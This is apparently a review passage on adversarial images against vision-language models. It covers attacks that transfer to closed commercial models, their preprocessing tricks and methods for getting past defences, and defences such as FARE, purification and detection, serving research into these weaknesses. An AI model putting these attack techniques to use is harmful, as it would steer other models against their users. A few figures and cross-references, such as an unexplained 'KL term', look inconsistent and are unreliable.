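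Perhaps two more passes through the data change a model early in training more than fine-tuning changes a fully trained one. This is a guess, because neither paper measured how much the weights changed. A jailbreak is also a different task from a single recommendation.

Schaeffer and colleagues got much better transfer by optimising the attack on several models closely related to the victim at once. With eight such models, the score on most victims came close to its maximum. Popular open models have many public variants, which an attacker might be able to use in this way against a company's private variant, although the researchers didn't test this.

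One victim model resisted even the attack built on the ensemble of eight. It had the same vision encoder and starting weights as related models, but the researchers had trained its projector alone before training the projector and language model together. They conclude that how image features enter the language model is critical to transfer.

### Other open models

Zhang and colleagues optimised their self-interpreting images on a 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 and tested them on five other models. Each cell shows the percentage of answers with the intended tone, first for unaltered images and then for altered ones.

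| Model | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna, 7B) | 15 / 32 | 12 / 43 | 73 / 86 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2, 7B) | 26 / 44 | 5 / 35 | 69 / 86 |
| InstructBLIP (13B) | 11 / 31 | 26 / 42 | 63 / 88 |
| LLaVA (13B) | 13 / 47 | 3 / 12 | 84 / 59 |
| GPT-4o | 28 / 23 | 5 / 6 | 67 / 83 |

Some transferred images worked better than images made for the victim model. InstructBLIP gave negative answers 42% of the time with transferred images, but only 18% with images optimised on InstructBLIP itself. Selection may explain this. To counter overfitting, the researchers tried ten versions of each image, saved at different points in the optimisation, and kept the most successful. If they judged success on the victim model, as seems likely, the transfer rates are biased upward, and a real attacker would need to query that model to match them.

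The images had the least effect on GPT-4o. Images meant to produce a positive tone made its positive answers rarer. Neutral answers rose by 16 points, but picking the best of ten versions would produce some increase by chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack may transfer weakly because GPT-4o processes images in an unknown way or uses a different encoder.

Schaeffer and colleagues had even less success transferring attacks between open models that weren't closely related. They optimised a jailbreak image on each of 30 models. Each image worked on its own model but on none of the others, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on models outside the group.

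Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which suggests that the extra models hardly constrained the optimisation. The researchers point out how much freedom an image offers. The number of possible 512 × 512 images, with colour values from 0 to 255, has about 1.9 million digits, while the number of possible 20-token text attacks has about 100. Many images may therefore work on all eight models without relying on anything that a ninth model shares.

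A later jailbreak paper, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), also attributes poor transfer to overfitting. Its attack restricts the optimisation and uses a smoother loss, and it transfers much better.

### Ensembles of encoders

Ensembles help more when the attacker matches features instead of output text. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) gives the usual objective, here for J public encoders:

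- Choose δ to minimise w₁ · L₁(f₁(x + δ), f₁(x_target)) + … + w_J · L_J(f_J(x + δ), f_J(x_target)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here fⱼ(x) stands for the features that encoder j computes from image x, Lⱼ measures how far apart two sets of features are, and wⱼ is encoder j's weight in the total.

In the toy model, optimising an image on several surrogates makes the attack stronger on the victim but weaker on each surrogate. Suppose that each pixel value has a typical sign, and that each model's weight has this sign with a probability of 80%, independently of the other models. An image optimised on one surrogate raises the victim's score by about 0.85. An image optimised on the sum of five surrogates' scores raises it by 1.25, and even an unlimited number of surrogates would raise it by only 1.42. The score of each of the five surrogates rises by 1.48, compared with 2.36 for an attack on that model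 alone. This loss of strength may be one reason why transfer attacks often use a budget of 16/255.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five surrogate models: three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 (an encoder trained without captions) and the 1-billion-parameter InternVL3. Their attack, IAU-FOA, matches both an overall summary of the target image and its local details. To match the details, it groups each image's patch features into ten clusters and pairs similar clusters, giving less weight to clusters without a good match. The attack also varies the image's brightness and colour balance during optimisation so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel values.

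The test used 1,000 pairs of source and target images, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Each victim model described the altered image and the target image in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as success. The attack succeeded in 86.3% of cases on average across six open models. It succeeded in about 82% of cases on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, so it can work even when the victim's encoder is not among the surrogates.

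The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, an attack transfers better when it matches clusters by similarity than when it matches every cluster to every other equally. But one condition is that correct matches push the image in a direction that helps the attack on the victim's model and incorrect matches don't, which assumes most of what a theory of transfer would need to explain. The proof also covers a simpler form of matching than the final attack uses.

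### Learned noise generators

Optimising each image on several encoders takes hundreds of steps. *AnyAttack* instead trains a network to produce the noise in one pass. The network takes the features of a target image and outputs noise of at most 16/255, which the attacker can add to any other picture. It learns to produce noise that brings an encoder's features for a random picture closer to the target's features than to those of the other images in the batch.

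Pre-training took 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on smaller datasets, using two more encoders as surrogates. The extra encoders raised success from 17.5% to 44.8% in a test of whether models matched the altered picture with the target's description.

The attacker trades precision for speed. The network never receives the picture it will alter, so it can't adapt the noise to it. The resulting captions only loosely resemble the target's. Their CIDEr scores, measured against captions that people wrote for the target image, were 20.3 on InstructBLIP, 13.3 on BLIP-2 and 5.3 on MiniGPT-4. For comparison, an unmodified BLIP-2 can score over 100 on ordinary photographs.

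### Closed models

Jia and colleagues ran the same test on eleven commercial models, five of them in August 2026. The table shows success rates for seven of the eleven and includes MPCAttack, an earlier ensemble attack, for comparison. All three attacks had the same perturbation budget.

| Victim | AnyAttack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 71.3% | 81.2% |
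| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 68.3% | 75.6% |

Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this kind of attack. Newer models aren't consistently harder to attack. Attack success fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but rose from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash.

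The criterion is fairly lenient, because a description can resemble the target's and still mention things from the source image. Jia and colleagues' success rates might fall under stricter questioning, as TokRA's did when the model also had to deny that the source content was present. Jia and colleagues also asked the victim model only for a description, so their results don't show whether it would answer other questions normally.

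AnyAttack's results depend heavily on the test. The AnyAttack paper reports success rates of 31% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini, using 100 target images and its loose relevance criterion. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the victim model named the target's class, which happened for 36.3% of images with GPT-4o and 7.8% with Claude 3.7. The much lower rates in the table are probably not due to stronger victim models, since Jia and colleagues found a rate of only 2.3% even on the older open model LLaVA-1.6. The groups used different criteria and may also have set up the generator differently.

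### Why the results disagree

Hu and colleagues' ensemble attack used three public encoders and a perturbation budget of 8/255, yet it made GPT-4o name the target class for 78.5% of 1,000 images. Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks on ensembles of eight complete VLMs failed on every model outside the ensemble. The perturbation budget can't explain the difference, because Schaeffer and colleagues' images could use any pixel values.

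The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. The attacks by Hu et al. and Jia et al. need the victim model to recognise an ordinary object. Many encoders represent such objects in compatible ways because they learned to recognise them. A universal jailbreak image has to make the language model abandon its usual behaviour across many requests, and no ordinary picture does that. The optimiser may therefore have to rely on features that have this effect only in the models it attacked.

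The criteria for success widen the gap, because naming one object or describing roughly the right scene takes a few correct words, while a jailbreak reply has to be both harmful and useful to the person asking.

These papers don't show how much each difference contributes. A cleaner test would keep the surrogates, victims and target captions the same and change only the loss, from one based on the encoder's features to one based on the probability of the output text. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open whether transfer attacks on VLMs exist.

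### Resizing and compression

An altered image usually passes through software before it reaches a model. When the software halves an image's width and height, it may replace each block of four pixels with their average. This preserves a change that raises all four values by 4 steps, but cancels one that raises two values by 4 steps and lowers the other two by the same amount. An attack that relies on fine patterns can therefore fail even on a model with the same weights as the one it was built on.

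Hu and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing how the target model preprocesses images. They optimised images through the preprocessing steps of either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7, and added a second term to the objective that discouraged success on the other model.

| Images optimised for | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model in particular | 78.5% | 13.5% |
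| GPT-4o's preprocessing | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3.7's preprocessing | 62.5% | 18.5% |

With 1,000 images, gains of 8 and 5 points are too large to be chance. They may understate the value of this knowledge, because the same pixels also have to satisfy the second term. Hu and colleagues don't report results without that term.

On Claude 3.7, the attack failed on more than 80% of images even when it accounted for the correct preprocessing steps, so preprocessing is not the main obstacle there. The surrogates' features may have resembled Claude's less than they resembled GPT-4o's. The table also implies that checking a suspicious image with one model can miss an attack aimed at another.

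Ordinary compression only slightly weakens an attack built for transfer. When Jia and colleagues saved altered images as JPEG files at quality 75, average success on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 80.3%. Both rates are high because the 100 image pairs in this test were apparently easier than average. All three attacks in the comparison did about ten points better on them than on the full 1,000. The relative loss of about 6% is therefore more informative than either rate.

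Attacks that need more precise control, such as TokRA, have had less testing of this kind.

### What open weights are worth against a different model

An attacker gains the most from open weights when the victim runs a model derived from the open one. Schlarmann and Hein's images worked on two such derived models without further optimisation. Both models still answered normally before giving the hidden recommendation.

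The most useful weights for attacking an unrelated model are those of public vision encoders. Jia and colleagues used four encoders and one very small VLM as surrogates, so withholding a large new model doesn't deprive attackers of the tools to attack it. For the same reason, publishing the model probably adds little risk for users of unrelated models, unless its encoder is an unusually good surrogate.

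A low transfer rate only partly protects a closed service, because an attacker with an ordinary account can test images on it and keep the ones that work. The attacker would have to repeat the tests whenever the provider changed the model or its image processing.

The attacks that have transferred to closed models so far mostly make the model respond as if one picture had the content of another, which an attentive user can notice by looking at the picture. Attacks that change the tone of otherwise apt answers hardly worked on GPT-4o. Schlarmann and Hein didn't test their delayed recommendations on closed models, and they describe attacks on models available only through an API as an open challenge.

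## Defences against altered images and what they cost

Much like attackers, defenders want to change how a VLM responds to altered images without changing how it responds to ordinary ones. Most defences lower the model's scores on ordinary images at least a little.

### Two undefended models

Even without a defence, some models lose more accuracy under attack than others. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, using an untargeted PGD attack on the images for 500 VQAv2 questions. The paper calls the Llama model "Vision-8B-2", but Meta's release with an 8-billion-parameter language model has 11 billion parameters in total.

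| Perturbation budget | LLaVA accuracy | Points lost | Llama accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | – | 42.8% | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 | 33.0% | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 | 37.4% | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 | 31.4% | 10.2 |

(Llama's last loss is relative to 41.6%, its clean score in a separate run.)

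Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was less accurate than LLaVA but more robust, especially at large budgets. At a budget of 8/255, however, Llama lost more points than LLaVA and a larger share of its original score (23% against 10%). Llama's score on unaltered images is also suspect, because Meta reports 75.2% on the full benchmark. Fox and colleagues think their prompt format or image processing probably caused most of the gap. Llama got most questions wrong even before the attack, so it had fewer correct answers to lose.

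The attack was also weak. Even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the picture with any other, LLaVA answered half of the questions correctly. Llama's accuracy rose as the budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255, which couldn't happen with a perfect optimiser. The attack ran for only 5 to 30 steps. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that a much longer series of attacks cut the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the same benchmark from 74.5% to zero at 4/255.

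Comparing two models couldn't establish a rule even if the attack were strong. These two differ in their encoders, language models, training data and the way image features enter the language model, and any of these differences could affect robustness. If accuracy and robustness were unrelated, the less accurate of two models would still be the more robust one about half the time. A better test is to make one model more robust and measure how its ordinary scores change.

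### Training an encoder on attacked images

The usual defence against altered images is adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it. Researchers often apply it to the vision encoder alone. As Jain and colleagues note, many VLMs reuse a pre-trained encoder and inherit its weaknesses, so one hardened encoder could protect several models.

Each round of training has two steps:

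1. The inner maximisation uses PGD to look for the permitted change to each training image that does the most damage to the current encoder.
2. The outer minimisation adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that damage.

The rounds have to alternate, because the most damaging change is different once the weights have moved.

TeCoA, an early method for CLIP, defines damage by classification, using a loss that rises when an altered image's features no longer match the name of the correct ImageNet class. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this training protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's classes, so it can distort features that matter for other purposes. They also note that the loss depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so training can change the vector's length arbitrarily, although VLMs use the length too.

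Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. It compares the altered image's features with those that the original encoder computed for the unaltered image. With φ for the new encoder and φ₀ for the original one, the objective is:

- Choose φ to minimise the sum, over training images x, of the largest value of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² that any image z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε can produce.

The unaltered image is one of the permitted images z, so a low loss also keeps the features of unaltered images near their original values. The KL term serves the same purpose for someone planting a backdoor. Because these features change little, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the projector or the language model.

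Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small changes to an image's features have only a limited effect on how well it matches a text. If the original feature vector has length 10 and the new one lies within 0.5 of it, the cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 0.1.

A toy encoder shows why making a model robust to altered images can reduce its accuracy. Suppose the encoder computes one feature, 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2. Image A, with pixels (1, 0.2), has a feature value of 2.6. Image B, with pixels (1, 0), has a feature value of 2.0. The attacker can shift either value by up to 0.2 × (2 + 3) = 1.0, which is more than the 0.6 needed to give A the same value as B.

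With weights of (2.3, 0) instead, both images have a feature of 2.3. This is 0.3 away from each original value, and the attacker can add at most 0.46 to that error, so the largest possible error falls from 1.0 to 0.76. But the encoder can no longer distinguish A from B. The two images differ by no more than the attacker's budget, so an encoder that fully resisted the attack would have to ignore the difference.

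### The price in ordinary accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues tested these encoders in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The scores in the table are averages over two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. The last column shows how often, in 150 attempts, a separate 10,000-step attack made the model output an exact sentence.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean score | Score at 2/255 | Score at 4/255 | Targeted success at 4/255 |
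|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 100% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 3.3% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 0% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 0% |

A larger training budget makes both methods more robust but lowers their clean scores. FARE balances the two much better than TeCoA at either budget. Neither method comes close to restoring normal answers under an untargeted attack, but both stop nearly all attempts to make the model output a particular sentence, which is the more useful attack for an adversary.

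The training itself took only about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. It consisted of two passes through ImageNet, with ten attack steps for each image.

The average includes some large losses. With FARE at 4/255, accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, fell by about a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.6%, while accuracy on VQAv2 fell only from 74.5% to 68.3%. The larger drop on TextVQA fits the toy example, since reading small print probably depends on the kind of fine detail that a robust encoder has to ignore. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoder alone, its accuracy at classifying satellite photographs fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. On one test of whether a given object is in a picture, LLaVA's score fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

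Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. FARE at 4/255 lowers the score on ordinary images by 11.2 points and raises it by 25.3 on images attacked within the same limit. If every point matters equally, the overall average improves only when attackers have altered more than 31% of the images. If they have altered one in 1,000, a point lost to an attack has to matter about 440 times as much as a point lost on an ordinary image. Such a difference is plausible for an agent that can spend money, but much less so for an app that captions holiday photographs. Zhang and colleagues, who made the self-interpreting images, observe that developers have hardly used adversarial training in language models, and suggest lost performance as one reason.

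Because of this trade-off, comparing only the highest robust scores can be misleading. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) instead compares methods at the same loss of clean accuracy. It studies models that recognise places from photographs, not VLMs, and scores them by how often the top match is correct. On one model, plain adversarial training reached a robust score of 56.1, compared with 47.3 for the paper's own method, ARAFT. But ARAFT lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy, while every version of plain training lost at least 5, and plain training overtook ARAFT's robust score only after losing 14.3.

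### Cheaper and larger successors

Later work has tried to reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images by changing what the encoder learns from or which parts of it are updated. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings language back into training, using better text than TeCoA's class names. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on web images with the same kind of loss that CLIP's developers used, and adds a penalty for features that drift from the original. The penalty markedly improved clean accuracy. An earlier method had gained nothing from a similar penalty, so the value of such a penalty seems to depend on the rest of the training.

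*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examines where robustness arises inside the encoder and finds that changing the deep layers tends to reduce clean accuracy and make robustness carry over less well to new data. Its method, R-Adapt, used 640 times fewer training images than FARE, or about 2,000 if FARE used all of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million. The paper reports gains over FARE of 10.8% in clean accuracy and 4.4% in robustness, averaged over 16 classification tests. Classification is easier than conversation, but the paper says the method also makes LLaVA and Qwen-VL more robust.

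*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* takes the opposite approach and uses far more training. Its best encoders, from the AdvXLCLIP family, learned from attacked images throughout their pre-training on web-scale image and text collections. The table gives COCO caption scores for LLaVA-1.5 with different encoders. The last column gives scores under a stronger series of attacks at the same budget.

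| Encoder | Adversarial training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | Short fine-tuning on ImageNet | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | From scratch on ImageNet | 77.3 | 53.5 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web-scale pre-training | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Web-scale pre-training, larger encoder | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

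AdvXLCLIP-L is the fairest comparison with CLIP because the two encoders are the same size. It scores only one point lower than CLIP on ordinary COCO captions and 3.9 points lower on TextVQA, where FARE loses 11.9. More adversarial training data can therefore make the trade-off much milder. But the adversarial pre-training adds expense, and these encoders don't keep CLIP's features, so a developer must also train the projector and language model to work with them. FARE needs neither the pre-training nor this further training.

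Schlarmann and colleagues wrote that hidden attacks on LLaVA's users were no longer possible with their encoder, FARE. This held at an attack budget of 4/255, but in the newer results, targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded again on a version of FARE trained at 4/255. AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed targeted attacks at both budgets.

Adversarial training of the rest of the VLM doesn't help when the encoder is weak. The same paper trained the projector and language model on attacked images but left the original CLIP encoder unchanged. On ordinary images, the average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both still dropped to zero under the strong attack. Perhaps the attacked features contained so little usable information that the language model learned to rely less on the image.

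With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training did increase robustness. Accuracy on questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2% under the strong attack but fell by 2.5 points on ordinary images. The trade-off was worse for captions, whose scores rose by 1.9 points under attack and fell by 4.0 points on ordinary images.

Newer architectures may be harder to protect in this way. Qwen3-VL sends features from several levels of its encoder to the language model, so a defender would have to preserve all of them. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate encoder to replace.

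### Processing the image first

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and process each image before it reaches the encoder. JPEG compression discards fine detail, resizing averages neighbouring pixels, and added random noise can disrupt the attacker's carefully arranged pattern. DiffPure, a purification method, goes further by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Ideally, this also removes the attacker's changes.

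Zhang and colleagues tried three of these methods on their self-interpreting images. The table shows the percentage of MiniGPT-4's answers that had the intended tone. The right-hand columns are for a second attack, which puts the changes in a visible patch.

| Processing | Hidden change: positive | Hidden change: negative | Visible patch: positive | Visible patch: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
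| None | 44% | 33% | 54% | 33% |
| JPEG compression | 23% | 10% | 52% | 26% |
| Gaussian noise | 66% | 32% | 55% | 32% |
| DiffPure | 23% | 11% | 25% | 18% |

Without any attack or processing, 18% of answers were positive and 16% were negative. JPEG compression and DiffPure therefore removed most or all of the effect of the hidden changes. The paper says that noise did too, but in its own figures noise hardly changed the rate of negative answers and made positive answers more common. The 66% rate of positive answers might be a copying error, since it is also the rate of neutral answers to unaltered images, but the result for negative answers would still contradict the paper's claim.

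The patch still worked after compression, but against DiffPure it did only slightly better than no attack. A patch is also easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can stay hidden and still get past these defences.

The paper doesn't report how the processing affects answers about ordinary pictures, so its test can't show how much these defences impair normal function. It warns that all three may lower performance on unaltered images, and that DiffPure relies on pictures resembling those used to train its diffusion model. For instance, a purifier trained on photographs might redraw the digits in a price chart.

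Noise worked much better in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Adding it to images before they reached an undefended LLaVA raised the model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on ordinary images. It also raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked images and those of the originals from 0.53 to 0.71. The two papers' results may conflict because Zhang and colleagues' attack used a larger budget and many training questions, which could have produced a pattern more resistant to noise.

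In the linear toy model, the attack at 4/255 raises the score by 2.36, while random noise four times as large shifts it by only about 0.02. Adding noise would therefore be useless against an attack on a linear model. It helps only when the attack depends on a precise combination of pixel values, and an attacker who expects noise can look for a combination that still works with noise added.

### Comparing altered copies

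A defender can try to detect altered images instead of repairing them. Zhang and colleagues made copies of each image by compressing, blurring, flipping or otherwise changing it, and compared the encoder's features for the copies with those for the image itself. An ordinary image and its copies should have similar features, but the changes may disrupt an attacker's pattern and make the features differ.

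On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.860 for ordinary images and 0.605 for attacked ones. Flipping the images separated the two groups especially well (0.990 against 0.706). On LLaVA, the averages were 0.452 and 0.396, too close to separate the groups reliably. Changing the colours on LLaVA gave attacked images the higher similarity (0.407 against 0.337), so a detector based on that test would flag the wrong images.

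A simpler check would compare the model's answers about the copies. If the model describes a train for one copy and produces an advertisement for another, the image has probably been altered. This requires a full run of the model for every copy, and answers about unaltered images can also vary in wording. The check would miss Schlarmann and Hein's delayed recommendations unless the defender happened to ask the trigger question. An attacker could also optimise the image so that the attack works on the copies.

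### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed for it. When the defence is random, such as added noise, an attacker can optimise the average result over many possible versions of the processing, a technique called expectation over transformation. With T for one random version, the objective is:

- Choose δ to minimise the average of L(T(x + δ)) over many versions T, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

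The noise defence for LLaVA still helped against an attack of this kind, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't hold against a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access. It therefore recommends noise for cases where the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know how the user processes images. (The paper calls this a black-box setting, although the attacker can compute the model's gradients.)

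Some defences appear to work only because they make gradients useless. If a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, a tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded result. The derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so ordinary PGD has no direction to follow and every attack in a PGD test would fail.

Rounding pixel values to the nearest multiple of 16 may leave the model just as vulnerable as before. A value of 118 rounds to 112, but raising it by 4 gives 122, which rounds to 128, so a change of 4 steps in the image becomes a change of 16 in what the model receives. With a budget of 4/255, about half of all pixel values are close enough to a boundary to cross it, each in only one direction. In a linear toy model, that direction helps the attacker half of the time. The average useful change is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4 steps per value, the same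 as without rounding. The attacker can find these changes by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Fox and colleagues summarise guidance from 2019 by Nicholas Carlini and others on how to avoid being misled by it. Testers should state what the attacker knows and can change, design attacks for the particular defence, and include attacks that don't need the defended model's gradients. If images made for a similar undefended model succeed where a direct attack fails, the direct attack is probably at fault. The attack's success rate should also approach 100% as the budget grows. Fox and colleagues also list weak attack settings as a pitfall, which applies to their own comparison of LLaVA and Llama.

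FARE holds up well against images optimised to attack the original CLIP encoder. At 4/255, these images cut LLaVA's COCO caption score to 3.1 when it used that encoder. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 105.3 on the same images, about the same as on ordinary pictures. This suggests that FARE is robust but does not prove it, because the two encoders may have different weaknesses. Direct attacks on LLaVA with FARE lowered the score much further. At 8/255, the score was 48.6 under the weaker attack and 17.9 under the stronger series of attacks, so a test with only the weaker attack would have considerably overstated FARE's robustness.

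Open weights let outsiders run these tests. Schlarmann and colleagues published their code and models, and two years later other researchers used the code to train a higher-resolution version of FARE and found that it failed at 8/255. With a closed model, outsiders can send altered images and read the replies, but they can't compute gradients through the defence, and they can't easily tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or the attack was weak. Publishing a defended model gives attackers the same access, so its defence has to work even when they know every detail except the random choices made for each image.
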